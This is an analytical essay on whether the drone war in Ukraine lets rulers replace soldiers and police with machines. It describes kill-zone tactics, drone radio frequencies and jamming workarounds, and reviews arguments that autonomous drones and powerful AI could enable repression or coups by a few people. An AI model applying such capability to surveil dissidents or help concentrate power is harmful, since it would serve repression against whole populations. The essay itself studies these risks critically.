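# What Ukraine's drone war implies for regimes seeking to replace human enforcers

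## What drones do at the front in Ukraine, and what enforcers do for a ruler

Drone warfare is fighting with unmanned machines, mostly small aircraft, that people steer remotely or that partly steer themselves. Several armies have used armed drones since the early 2000s. The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the first large war in which cheap drones cause most of the casualties, and it has changed how many people it takes to hold ground. In parts of the front, a handful of Ukrainian infantry per kilometre, with drone crews some way behind them, now stop attacks that would once have taken several hundred soldiers to stop.

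Every ruler depends on enforcers, the soldiers, police officers, secret policemen, militiamen and mercenaries who use or threaten force on the ruler's behalf. Enforcers cost money, and they can refuse orders, stand aside or change sides. Rulers have fallen when enough enforcers did so. The war has raised the question of whether a few drone crews, if they can close a strip of land to an army, could also hold down a city. Some writers think they can, or soon will be able to, and expect rulers to suppress a population, occupy a country or seize a state with few or no soldiers and police. Others reply that machines can make ground deadly without making anybody obey, or that cheap drones will help a ruler's opponents at least as much.

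Area denial means making a place too dangerous to enter or use, without being present in it. Population control means getting the people of a place to obey orders, from staying off the streets to paying taxes. The front in Ukraine provides strong evidence about area denial. How far that evidence applies to population control depends on how the drones get their results and on what enforcers do day to day.

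### How the kill zone works

The kill zone is the strip on both sides of the front where drones are likely to find and strike anyone who moves. Crews behind the line keep small scouting drones over it day and night and watch the live video. Many of these drones are quadcopters (aircraft with four rotors) like those hobbyists buy. Drones supply 86 per cent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews. One operator in the study said that an off-the-shelf quadcopter reaches 3 km, and that with better antennas and signal boosters it can fly 15 km out and back if nobody jams it.

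Darkness does not hide the people below, because thermal cameras pick up body heat. In *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), a Ukrainian brigade spokesman tells NPR that a group of soldiers needs four hours to walk one kilometre, because they hide whenever they hear a drone and wait for it to pass. The few infantry who stay forward live underground in positions of two to four people. They do much the same job as the cameras, reporting Russian movements to the drone crews.

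The crews and the infantry feed what they see into Delta, a Ukrainian program that combines drone video, sensors and weapons in one live map. All Ukrainian units have had to use it since August 2025. A commander can use the map to order a strike on a target that someone else's drone has found.

The usual weapon is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small aircraft that typically carries explosives. Its pilot wears goggles that show the picture from its camera. A radio-controlled one can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). FPV drones are fast and small enough to chase a man through a doorway. In Reuters's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier whose knee was shattered by an FPV drone says he and two comrades had run into a building, not expecting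 the drone to follow them in. Another soldier, whose job is shooting drones down, once counted 54 attacking a single target within an hour. Heavier drones with several rotors drop bombs and carry food and ammunition to the most forward positions.

The radio link between pilot and drone is the weak point, and both armies work hard to jam it. Drone makers have responded by using more frequencies. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy found, they ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover that range. Pilots now control some drones through a thin optical cable, which jammers cannot affect. Other drones carry software that steers them for the last stretch, when the signal is most likely to fail.

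People inside the strip still need water, batteries and ammunition, and someone has to bring out the wounded, but lorries cannot get near. Supplies used to pass from lorries to pickups, then to motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot, who were the easiest to kill. Ground robots are now used on this last stretch. They are unmanned vehicles on wheels or tracks that a soldier drives remotely or that partly drive themselves. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that in one leading Ukrainian brigade about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. Russian drones and mines often destroy the robots. Soldiers lost six of them trying to fetch a comrade who had been stuck near Russian positions for 33 days, and the seventh brought him home.

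Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The count comes from a system that gives units points for each logged mission, which they can spend on equipment, so units have a strong reason to log every run. Still, a fourfold rise in nine months is far too large to be explained by logging alone. Robots have taken only a few positions without soldiers, and Russian drones repelled an assault by 28 armed robots described in November (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

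### How deep, how deadly and how thinly held

The strip has grown. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) put its depth at 15 to 25 km from the front line in May 2026. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026), Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, who commands the Ukrainian corps north of Pokrovsk, said it was 20 to 25 km deep on both sides in his sector and expected it to reach 30 km by the end of the year. NPR's figure in October was 10 to 20 miles (roughly 16 to 32 km).

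These numbers differ partly because the danger falls gradually with distance, so the depth a commander quotes depends on the level of risk counted as deadly. The French analyst Clément Molin divides the Ukrainian side's kill zone into four belts, according to *Военный аналитик назвал особенности украинской килл-зоны на фронте* (2026), a Russian-language DonPress report from late November. In the first 5 km or so beyond the Russian trenches, Ukrainian crews hunt for small groups trying to slip through. Further in, up to about 30 km, they mainly attack infantry, and as far as FPV drones can fly they also break up gatherings of troops and cut supply routes. Past 30 km they use winged drones and FPV drones with extra range.

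A French research institute cited by Reuters estimates that drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025. Molloy also gives about 80 per cent. Lasiichuk, a serving Ukrainian general, attributes 70 to 80 per cent of the damage on both sides in his sector to drones and under 30 per cent to artillery. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put drones' share of strikes at 95 per cent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This can be consistent with the other figures because many strikes hit nobody. Both men have reasons to advertise the drones of a country at war, but the outside estimates are close to Lasiichuk's.

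The number of soldiers on the ground is the figure that matters most to the question about rulers. *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* (Axe, August 2025) reports that Rob Lee and Michael Kofman, two analysts back from a visit, found that Ukraine had as few as six infantry per kilometre of front in some sectors. An army would normally put a battalion of several hundred on that length of front. In October 2026 Lee told NPR that in many places there were fewer than ten per mile, which is about the same density. Because Lee is a source for both figures, the second doesn't independently confirm the first, but it suggests that the thin line has held for more than a year.

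Ukraine had only six soldiers per kilometre of front largely because its combat brigades were short of around 100,000 trained infantry in 2025. Small Russian groups, on foot or on motorcycles, have wandered for miles behind this thin line. Russia stopped sending armoured vehicles forward in most places because they were easy targets, and turned to groups of one to three men who use ravines, woods and bad weather for cover. Euromaidan Press estimated in May 2026 that 60 to 70 per cent of these men die before they reach Ukrainian lines, which means that up to 40 per cent arrive. The Institute for the Study of War describes a front on which Russian and Ukrainian positions are intermixed and neither side holds a continuous line. Drones have made the front almost impassable to a large force and extremely dangerous to a man on foot, but small groups still get through.

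### How much people still decide

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. By that definition, most drones at the front are not yet autonomous weapons, though many contain software that does part of the pilot's work. McAuliffe (2026), a weapons specialist, writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russian and Ukrainian drones have used AI in combat to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them. In September she judged that a battlefield of fully autonomous drones had not yet arrived but was plausible within the next few years. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported the same month, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and constant communication"), that AI helps drones navigate, spot targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

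Newer reporting shows the line blurring. In October, Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator") described Ukrainian units whose software detects a target from a kilometre away, when the human may not see it, and aims at it with a small square on the screen. On the Russian side, at least one drone reportedly chose its own target and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer for running AI and unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Such cases show that the technology works well enough to kill, but its share of strikes is much less clear.

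Ground robots are further behind. At the end of October, a Ukrainian regiment in the Kharkiv sector made its first supply run with a robot that drove itself 19 km, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). There were more than 31,000 robot missions that month, and soldiers probably drove nearly all the other robots remotely, since a single autonomous trip was still news.

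A drone pilot can refuse a ruler's order just as a rifleman can. A force that copied Ukraine's methods as they stood in late 2026 would need fewer people in dangerous positions, and each of them could do far more harm, but it would still consist of people. Only weapons that choose their own targets would remove the pilot's ability to refuse, and people would still have to build, launch and repair them.

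### What the results depend on

Neither army has made a large breakthrough since late 2023, and Russia needed 22 months to take Pokrovsk. Because the front has hardly moved, drone crews can face the same fields for months, and they learn the paths, prepare hiding places and build up stocks. The Institute for the Study of War stresses that drones are effective in combination with artillery, crewed weapons and deep, prepared defences. The brigade spokesman who spoke to NPR listed mines and artillery alongside drones when he explained what makes the strip so deadly.

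The kill zone is not permanent either. In the spring of 2026 Ukrainian armoured vehicles attacked into it again, and in March some got 19 km behind earlier Russian positions. Strikes on Russian air defences and supply roads had helped make this possible, as had a campaign to kill the pilots of Rubikon, Russia's best drone unit, and SpaceX's blocking of Russian users from Starlink, its satellite internet service. A kill zone lasts as long as one side can keep its pilots alive, connected and supplied, which the other side constantly tries to prevent.

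Another condition at the front is that few civilians are in the open, since most of the people who lived in the strip have left and those who remain stay under cover as much as they can. A pilot who sees a man creeping along a hedge towards the trenches can assume that he is an enemy soldier, and will usually be right, without knowing his name or what he thinks. Where civilians do live within range of the drones, as in Kherson, Russian crews have attacked them as well.

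Counting only the infantry in the forward trenches leaves out nearly all the people and production needed to hold the front. Ukraine's armed forces number roughly a million people. If the whole 1,200 km front had only six infantry per kilometre, that would make about 7,200 soldiers, less than 1 per cent of the total. The others fly drones, fire artillery, repair, drive, cook, train, guard and plan, and each drone crew has its own support staff. More than 500 Ukrainian companies were building FPV drones in 2025, and the country expected to make 10 million drones in 2026. Pilots are also hard to recruit. When Russia tried to recruit students for its drone forces, it reached 16 per cent of its target in four months, a Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent.

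Some of these conditions make drones harder to use in Ukraine than they would be for a ruler at home. Each army in Ukraine faces an enemy with jammers, interceptor drones, artillery and satellites, yet drones still get through. A crowd in a city square has none of these. Flying a camera or a bomb over unarmed people is much easier than flying one over an enemy brigade, and a government whose opponents cannot shoot back would not need 10 million drones a year. How much it would gain from using drones against them depends on the task.

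### What enforcers do for a ruler

Of the jobs enforcers do for a ruler, defeating armed rivals is the closest to what drone crews do in Ukraine, so the Ukrainian evidence applies most directly to it. A ruler may face guerrillas, a mutinous regiment, a breakaway province or a foreign army, and needs people who can destroy them or at least keep them away.

Most enforcers spend most of their time watching and identifying people. A secret police force uses informers, files, intercepted messages, cameras and interrogations to find out who wrote a leaflet, who lent a flat for a meeting and who is related to whom. A scouting drone can show that someone is crossing a field at night, but the secret police need to know who it was and why. Without that knowledge, a ruler cannot use selective violence, which is aimed at particular people for what they have done, and is left with indiscriminate violence,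 which falls on whoever happens to be there.

Dispersing crowds is a different skill. Police have to move thousands of people out of a square, and often their only offence is being there. The ruler usually prefers not to kill many of them, so police use cordons, batons, tear gas and water cannon, though sometimes they shoot. Afterwards the protesters go home, and the ruler still needs them to work.

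An arrest requires someone to seize a person, search them and take them away. Guards must then watch the prisoner day and night throughout the sentence. A prisoner is also more useful to a secret police force than a corpse, because the prisoner can give information and their family has a reason to obey.

Enforcers guard places such as the palace, the ministries, the television station, power plants, bridges, borders and the homes of important people. This resembles area denial, and drones could clearly take over part of it. But a guard at a ministry has to let the right people in every morning, while the kill zone in Ukraine shuts out nearly everyone, including its defenders' own ambulances. A military doctor in Kharkiv told Reuters that the drone threat to vehicles had raised the average time for evacuating the wounded to more than three days.

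Enforcers also back up the administration. Somebody has to check papers at roadblocks, enforce curfews, fetch conscripts, evict families and collect taxes from people who don't want to pay. Clerks do much of this work by letter, and people obey the letters largely because they know enforcers may come if they don't. The work is dull and there is a lot of it, but a state that stops doing it soon runs out of money and soldiers.

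### Internal repression, occupation and coup

How much each of these jobs matters depends on the situation. In Ukraine, two states are fighting along a front line, while a ruler who wants to do without enforcers will mostly be in one of three other situations.

Internal repression is a ruler's use of force against the country's own people to stay in power. The ruler already has police, courts, tax records, identity cards, a shared language with the population and often many supporters. Armed rivals may be few or absent, so the work is mostly surveillance, arrests and crowd control. The particular danger for the ruler is that the enforcers come from the same population, so a conscript facing a crowd may recognise his neighbour in it.

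Occupation is a state's control of territory it does not lawfully rule, such as the parts of Ukraine that Russia's army has taken. The occupier's soldiers are foreigners, so they are less likely to side with the inhabitants, but they also know less about them. They may not speak the language well or know who anyone is, and the old officials may have fled with the files. The occupier needs enforcers for all their usual jobs, first of all against armed rivals, because resistance fighters may get weapons and information from across the front line. To govern, it has to find local people willing to work for it and keep them alive.

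A coup is an attempt by a small group, usually with part of the army or the security services, to take over the state against its rules within hours or days. The plotters need to seize or isolate a few leaders, hold a few buildings, cut or capture communications, and convince everyone else who is armed that the matter is settled, but they do not yet need to control the population. The rest of the army could nearly always crush them if it acted together, so a coup's success depends on whether the other enforcers fight, join in or wait to see who wins.

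## The case that drones will free rulers from their enforcers

Coup plotters have to guess what the rest of the army will do. Established rulers are just as uncertain about their enforcers, though this usually shows only in a crisis. Writers who expect drones to change politics argue that dependence on enforcers has always limited tyrants, and that machines that carry out any order would remove the limit.

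### Why even a tyrant needs helpers

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that a few people can govern a great many only through "opinion", because the governed are always stronger. By opinion he meant people's beliefs about the usefulness of the government, the ruler's right to rule and the right to property. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", but he depended on his guards and had to lead them "like men, by their opinion". Such guards could turn on their rulers. In 1250 Egypt's mamluks, soldiers whom the sultans had bought as slaves, killed their sultan and took over the country. In the year 193 Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

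Hume also thought a tyrant could not rule by fear alone, because he is one man and "his bodily force can reach but a small way". People fear him only if others already obey him, and he has to win over those others by some means besides fear. This argument is hard to dispute for a ruler with a sword, but it would not apply to a ruler whose weapons could cross a city and strike without anyone's help.

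Hannah Arendt, a German-American political theorist, noticed this exception more than two centuries later. In *On Violence* (1970), she distinguished power from violence, which people usually treat as the same thing. Power, in her sense, is the ability of people to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together, so it requires many people. Violence relies on implements, which multiply the strength of whoever holds them, so a few people can do a great deal of it.

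Arendt thought that power normally decides who rules, even under a dictator. She argued that governments have always had much better weapons than their people, so improvements in weapons make hardly any difference. The outcome depends on whether the army and police are prepared to use them. Once they are unwilling, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Even slave owners, outnumbered by their slaves, depended more on solidarity with other owners than on superior force. Arendt concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers.

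Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". The idea came from the engineer M. W. Thring, who had predicted that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". Arendt had quoted his forecast in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the essay that grew into the book. Thring was badly wrong about the timing. Nearly sixty years later, every army still consists mostly of people.

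Arendt wrote that the man with the button could "destroy" people, not that he could govern them, and those who quote the passage rarely discuss the difference. A few pages later she added that a gun can produce instant and perfect obedience but never power. In her terms, a ruler with robot soldiers would have obedient subjects but no supporters. She believed this could last long enough to crush an unarmed movement, and that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" against Stalin or Hitler. She also believed that rulers who replace power with violence lose their own power. Her book therefore supports the claim that robots could defeat a population much more than the claim that they could run a country.

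Somebody would still have to build, program and repair the robots. Roger Berkowitz addresses this objection in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), which applies Arendt's remark to drones. He accepts that no tyrant is fully independent, but argues that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs far more easily than people who arrest and kill dissenters. This is plausible, since a technician who replaces a battery in a hangar doesn't have to look at the person the drone will be sent after, and may never find out who that person was.

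### What happens when troops refuse

In November 2012 Tom Malinowski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, argued against autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that human troops can refuse orders. He listed leaders who failed to take or keep power because their troops would not fire on their own people: the communists who tried to restore the Soviet Union in 1991, Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. He then asked readers to imagine Syria's Bashar al-Assad with drones that would track and kill protest leaders, or fire automatically on any group of more than five people. He wrote that such a ruler would have something no dictator had ever had, "an army that will never refuse an order".

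Assad's later career fits the argument only imperfectly, because his troops obeyed horrifying orders for years before they deserted him. Syrian troops fired on protesters in 2011, and enough of them kept fighting, with Russian and Iranian help, to keep him in office for another thirteen years. In late 2024, soldiers abandoned their positions as rebels advanced, and his government fell in less than two weeks.

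Jordan Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025) goes further and holds that most soldiers would never fire on civilians even under a direct order, but the Chinese army did so in Beijing in 1989, and Egyptian police killed hundreds of people before the army let Mubarak fall. The better argument is that a ruler cannot know in advance whether the troops will obey. Their refusal to shoot often ends a regime, so a cautious ruler will sometimes make concessions instead of giving the order. Machines would remove both the refusals and the uncertainty. Fisher adds that they would also prevent leaks, since employees who carry out an illegal order can still tell the public about it.

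### Guns, crowds and cheap robot armies

Arendt thought that ordinary people's weapons counted for little, but the economics writer Noah Smith thinks they have counted for a great deal. He explained why in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), which the news site Quartz ran as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. For about a thousand years up to 1400, he wrote, noblemen who had trained all their lives to fight on horseback ruled the battlefield. Then a farmer with a gun and two weeks of training could shoot one of them out of the saddle. Winning wars came to depend on motivating large numbers of ordinary men, which gave those men political weight. Guns also let poor guerrillas outlast rich armies, and Smith noted that the United States had spent far more in Iraq and Afghanistan than its opponents had. Even Stalin and Mao had to win hearts and minds, he wrote, and their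 regimes eventually gave way to something less horrible when people stopped believing in them.

Smith predicted that once autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry at any scale, their owners would be able to do as they liked to everyone else. He called these owners "Robot Lords" and expected their rule to survive changes in popular opinion that would have brought down earlier tyrannies.

Guns alone cannot have produced political equality, because kings commanded armies with guns for centuries before most men could vote. Smith hedged on this point, writing that the gun "might" have been what liberated people, alongside the printing press, capitalism and the sailing ship.

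His economic argument is stronger. He noted that the governments of Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran get much of their money from natural resources instead of their people's labour, and work hard to prevent revolts. If robots did most of the work in other countries too, rulers there could be in a similar position. A ruler who needs neither soldiers nor workers doesn't have to control people's behaviour in detail, only keep them away from the mines, farms and power stations. Drone crews already achieve this kind of area denial at the front in Ukraine, so the battlefield result would carry over almost unchanged for such a ruler. No state is in that position in 2026, and even the oil monarchies of the Gulf depend on millions of foreign workers.

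*The window for political revolution is closing soon*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum known mainly for discussion of AI, describes how a crowd can overcome a ruler's guards. If some of its members absorb a soldier's bullets, others can reach him before he reloads and take his gun. Other guards who see this start to doubt that the ruler will last and change sides to save themselves, which makes the ruler's fall even more likely. Machines would stop this process at both points, because a hundred more could replace each one the crowd destroyed, and none would change sides to save itself.

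If rulers fall mainly because their enforcers refuse orders, as in Arendt's account, a drone with a human pilot changes rather little, since the pilot can refuse too. But piloted drones could already make a large difference if rulers fall mainly because armed crowds and guerrillas can beat their troops, as in Smith's account. People still fly most of the drones in Ukraine, so the fighting there is better evidence for Smith's argument than for Arendt's.

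### Machines that need no reward

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics and politics of autonomous weapons, made the most explicit version of the argument in March 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. Her first premise comes from a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues about how leaders stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep. The coalition runs to millions of voters in a democracy but may be a few thousand officers, officials and party bosses in a dictatorship. A leader stays in power by giving the coalition enough money, status or good policy that its members don't prefer a rival.

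Roff's second premise is that enforcers are among the people a repressive ruler must satisfy. Every authoritarian regime so far has needed humans to terrorise its population, and in her words they are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle". Enforcers who are unhappy with their share can let opponents go, sell information or join a plot, so the ruler has to keep paying them.

The third premise is that autonomous weapons need no pay rises and cannot defect. Roff imagined linking them to systems that track people's movements, read their social media and recognise faces, gestures or even intentions, so that the weapons could find new threats as well as attack known ones. She expected the technology to spread, through open sale or the black market, to states that could not develop it. The low price of FPV drones in Ukraine has made that spread much more plausible, although the recognition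 software would be harder to obtain.

She concluded that the ruler could do without much of the coalition and frighten the remaining members into support instead of paying them. Suppose a ruler spends $1 billion a year on the loyalty of 100,000 people, or $10,000 each. If machines replace 90,000 of them, the ruler can pay the others ten times as much, or pay them the old rate and keep $900 million. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because a rival who needed only the same 10,000 people could also make them a generous offer.

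Roff answered two objections. The first was that leaders also need large bureaucracies, and that bureaucrats want something in return for their support. She agreed, but replied that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression without human oppressors. This is a fair reply, since the history of earlier dictatorships cannot settle the question, but it gives no reason to think that a machine-run one would work. The second objection was that terror rarely works for long. She thought this would depend on the regime, and that rulers with oil money, foreign aid or advanced technology might sustain it and so encourage others to try. One reader commented that even riot robots under remote human control would let a regime survive with fewer loyal people.

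The weakest step in the argument is the move from paying supporters to frightening them. Roff assumed that the ruler alone would control the weapons. If a security chief or a few engineers controlled the software, they could use it against the ruler, which would make them the most important members of the coalition. So whether a ruler gains from automated repression depends heavily on who controls the weapons.

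### How Ukraine entered the argument

Malinowski, Smith and Roff all made their arguments before the full-scale invasion. In November 2025, Smith wrote in Asia Times that the war had "utterly vindicated" his prediction. Critics had told him years earlier that jamming would defeat drones and that drones would never carry enough firepower to dominate a battlefield. Smith answered them by quoting the analyst Michael Kofman's description of the kill zone.

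The fighting in Ukraine has borne out Smith's military forecast, although both armies still need some infantry. He acknowledged that people still fly the drones and that the supply of skilled pilots limits how many can be in the air at once, but he expected AI to change this soon. The article has nothing further about Robot Lords and is mostly about which countries can make enough drones to win wars. The war could not have tested his political forecast, which depends on the military one, because Ukraine is defending itself against an invader.

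In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that autocracies can be only so repressive because they need people to carry out orders, and people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. His worst case is a swarm of millions or billions of autonomous armed drones that could defeat any army and suppress dissent "by following around every citizen". He cites the war in Ukraine as a sign that drone warfare has arrived, though the drones there are not yet fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what might come. He adds that drones have been key to Ukraine's defence.

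Keeping a small quadcopter above every person at all times would take at least three drones per person, because each one flies for roughly half an hour and then needs at least an hour to recharge. A country of 40 million people would need at least 120 million drones, twelve times as many as wartime Ukraine expected to make in 2026. A ruler could get most of the benefit by using drones to follow only the few thousand people who matter and watching everyone else through phones and street cameras.

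Surveillance is a separate and probably more important part of Amodei's argument. He expects sufficiently powerful AI to break into almost any computer and interpret all the communications it finds. It could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at once. A ruler could use such a system to identify whom to send the drones after, which cameras on battlefield drones cannot do. Amodei's case therefore depends mostly on future AI, and the evidence from Ukraine covers only the smaller part about weapons.

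Amodei worries about democracies as well. Their safeguards against using the army at home work partly because many people would have to cooperate, and he fears that a drone army would need too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run it alone. *AI-enabled coups*, from the research group Forethought, raises the same worry about military robots that obey one person or a small group. Amodei doesn't think a balance of power between states would protect their populations, because each state could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with. He sells AI and wants the United States to stop China from buying advanced chips, so he has reasons to stress how powerful the technology will be. However, he also names AI companies among the possible abusers, which goes against his commercial interest.

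*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a LessWrong post from spring 2026, gives Ukraine a larger role. Its history resembles Smith's, with armoured horsemen favouring aristocracy and gunpowder favouring mass armies and therefore democracy. In the twentieth century, it argues, great powers needed weapons so expensive that only systems their people widely believed in could afford enough of them. The post suggests that this may be ending, because advantage now comes from operational knowledge and mass-produced smart weapons. It cites the war in Ukraine as an example of drones against riflemen, and the war in Iran as an example of an informed side against an uninformed one.

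According to the post, states may then find that their ability to make weapons no longer depends on their popularity, that robots will follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and that finding and killing dissenters is fairly cheap. Mass protests would be easier to ignore, although individual hackers and saboteurs could still do great damage. A footnote compares autonomous weapons to police recruited from a different ethnic group so that they feel little sympathy for the people they control. The comparison is apt, because rulers have long chosen enforcers with weak ties to the population to make refusal less likely. Such enforcers, including the mamluks, still had their own interests.

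Ukraine fits poorly with the claim that weapons no longer depend on popularity. Its drone crews depend on a large army and hundreds of companies, in a country where most people want to resist the invader. Even Russia, with a larger population and a more repressive government, has struggled to recruit pilots. At least in 2026, a drone force still needs a good deal of willing cooperation. Readers of the post also objected that a government cannot get much out of a population that refuses to accept it.

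### What must be true for the result to carry over

Rulers who still want taxes, workers and recruits from their people need more from drones than the armies in Ukraine do. The result from the front applies to these rulers only if four conditions hold.

1. Drones can control people as well as ground. In the kill zone it is enough to stop people from moving. A ruler needs them to go to work, pay taxes and obey officials, which means that the threat from above has to make them do things as well as stop them.

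2. Drones, or the systems that direct them, can find the right people. Roff's and Amodei's rulers both know who their opponents are. If a ruler doesn't know, people who keep quiet are no safer than people who rebel.

3. Machines can do more than kill. They have to be able to disperse a crowd without a massacre and take a suspect alive, or the ruler must be able to manage without doing either.

4. The system needs few loyal humans. Pilots, technicians, programmers and commanders must together be fewer, or easier to control, than the enforcers they replace. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the pilots, which helps with this condition but does little for the other three.

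## The case that drones can deny ground but cannot govern people

Sceptics mainly doubt whether machines that control ground can also control people. They make two arguments, which writers often conflate. The military argument is that drones make land dangerous to enter but cannot search, clear, hold or administer it. The political argument is that rulers want people to work, pay taxes and stay quiet, and that threats of death alone do not make them do so. The political argument could be right even if the military one is wrong, because robots that could hold ground might still be unable to make a shopkeeper declare his income.

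### Why many soldiers think drones cannot hold ground

Small Wars Journal's *Drones Are Game-Changing, But They Are Not the Answer* (2025) gives the most systematic version of the military argument. It lists six tasks an army must accomplish to win a land war. To pass the test for each task, drones must meet a condition that varies by task and also control the ground.

| Task | Condition that changes | Can drones meet it, according to Small Wars Journal? |
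|---|---|---|
| Take ground | Defeat the force occupying it | Sometimes, for a while, as in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia in 2020, but not in Ukraine |
| Retake lost ground | Defeat the force occupying it | Same answer |
| Clear difficult ground, such as a city or a forest | Remove the enemy from it | No |
| Hold ground | Defeat counterattacks | Yes in theory, with few real cases |
| Seal a border | Defeat counterattacks along it | Yes in theory, with few real cases |
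| Protect the population | Prevent harm to civilians | No |

According to the article, drones can never control ground, so they fail all six tasks, including the two in which they might repel a counterattack.

These six findings are closer to one, because the article treats control largely as physical presence, which a flying machine cannot have. Aerial drones would therefore fail every task however well they fought. The article also underrates what drones had already done in Ukraine. When it came out in August 2025, they were already stopping Russian attacks on a very thinly held front, which goes well beyond a theoretical ability to defeat an attack. Its author calls drones strategically irrelevant but also accepts that mass-producing them let Ukraine stave off strategic defeat, and it is hard to see how both can be true.

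The article's criticism that Ukraine's drones had retaken no territory is also partly out of date. Ukraine's offensives in 2026 retook more than 800 square kilometres, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, whose count is reported in UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground*. Drones helped open the way, but the offensives also included crewed armoured vehicles and a 15 km underground assault, so the figure doesn't show how much drones could have retaken alone.

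The article's argument about cover is stronger. People under attack from the air go where aircraft cannot reach them. Before Operation Goodwood, the British attack near Caen in July 1944, German defenders hid underground or left the area while bombers struck it. They lost little, returned to their positions and inflicted heavy losses on the British troops who followed. In Gaza, Israel had a large advantage in drones over Hamas and still had to send soldiers into the streets and tunnels. Walls protect people less now that FPV drones can follow them indoors, but the drone usually explodes once inside, and it cannot lift a trapdoor, search a drawer or question the neighbours.

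Other sceptics make a similar point about searching and clearing. When small groups of Russian soldiers get into a town, soldiers have to go in to clear and hold it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. In *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a comment published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the land warfare researcher Robert Tollast expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. Armies send infantry with tanks because a tank's crew can shoot anyone crossing the open ground in front of it but sees little close by, and a man in a cellar can wait until the tank has passed. The retired Turkish general Yavuz Türkgenci would keep tanks because they can occupy ground and challenge an enemy to retake it, which drones cannot yet do, according to Small Wars Journal's *Conceptualizing Land War in the Digital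 Age* (2026).

The Spectator's *The drone delusion* (2026) comes closest to a ruler's concerns. It argues that drones "cannot administer control" because they run out of batteries and ammunition, depend on data links and specialist operators, struggle to take prisoners and cannot search people at a checkpoint.

Some of these objections are much weaker for a ruler at home, since a crowd has no jammers or artillery. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that ground robots do badly on broken ground under fire and can lose their radio links in bad weather or difficult terrain. A police robot would drive on tarmac and could use the government's own telephone network, though stairs and locked doors would still be obstacles.

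The objection about searching applies equally to domestic policing. Suppose the secret police believe that someone in a block of 200 flats is printing leaflets. Drones can watch the entrances and kill anyone who leaves, but finding that person means going into the flats, opening cupboards and comparing what people say. Drones could also destroy the whole building, but that would punish 199 households that had nothing to do with the leaflets.

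### Positions that robots have taken

The claim that robots play no part in taking territory was already wrong when Small Wars Journal published it. In December 2024 Khartiia, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, attacked Russian positions near Hlyboke, north of Kharkiv, with more than 50 unmanned machines and no infantry. *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025) describes the operation for the US Army. Large drones laid mines, relayed radio signals and kept watch, while FPV drones hit ground targets. Some ground robots reportedly carried heavy machine guns. Others carried anti-tank mines and were meant to blow up inside Russian strongpoints. The brigade had planned for five months and rehearsed extensively. It lost two machines to mud and none to Russian fire.

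After the Russians lost the position, Ukrainian soldiers had to go in to secure and hold it. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* cites a brigade spokesperson who said the soldiers found Russian bodies there.

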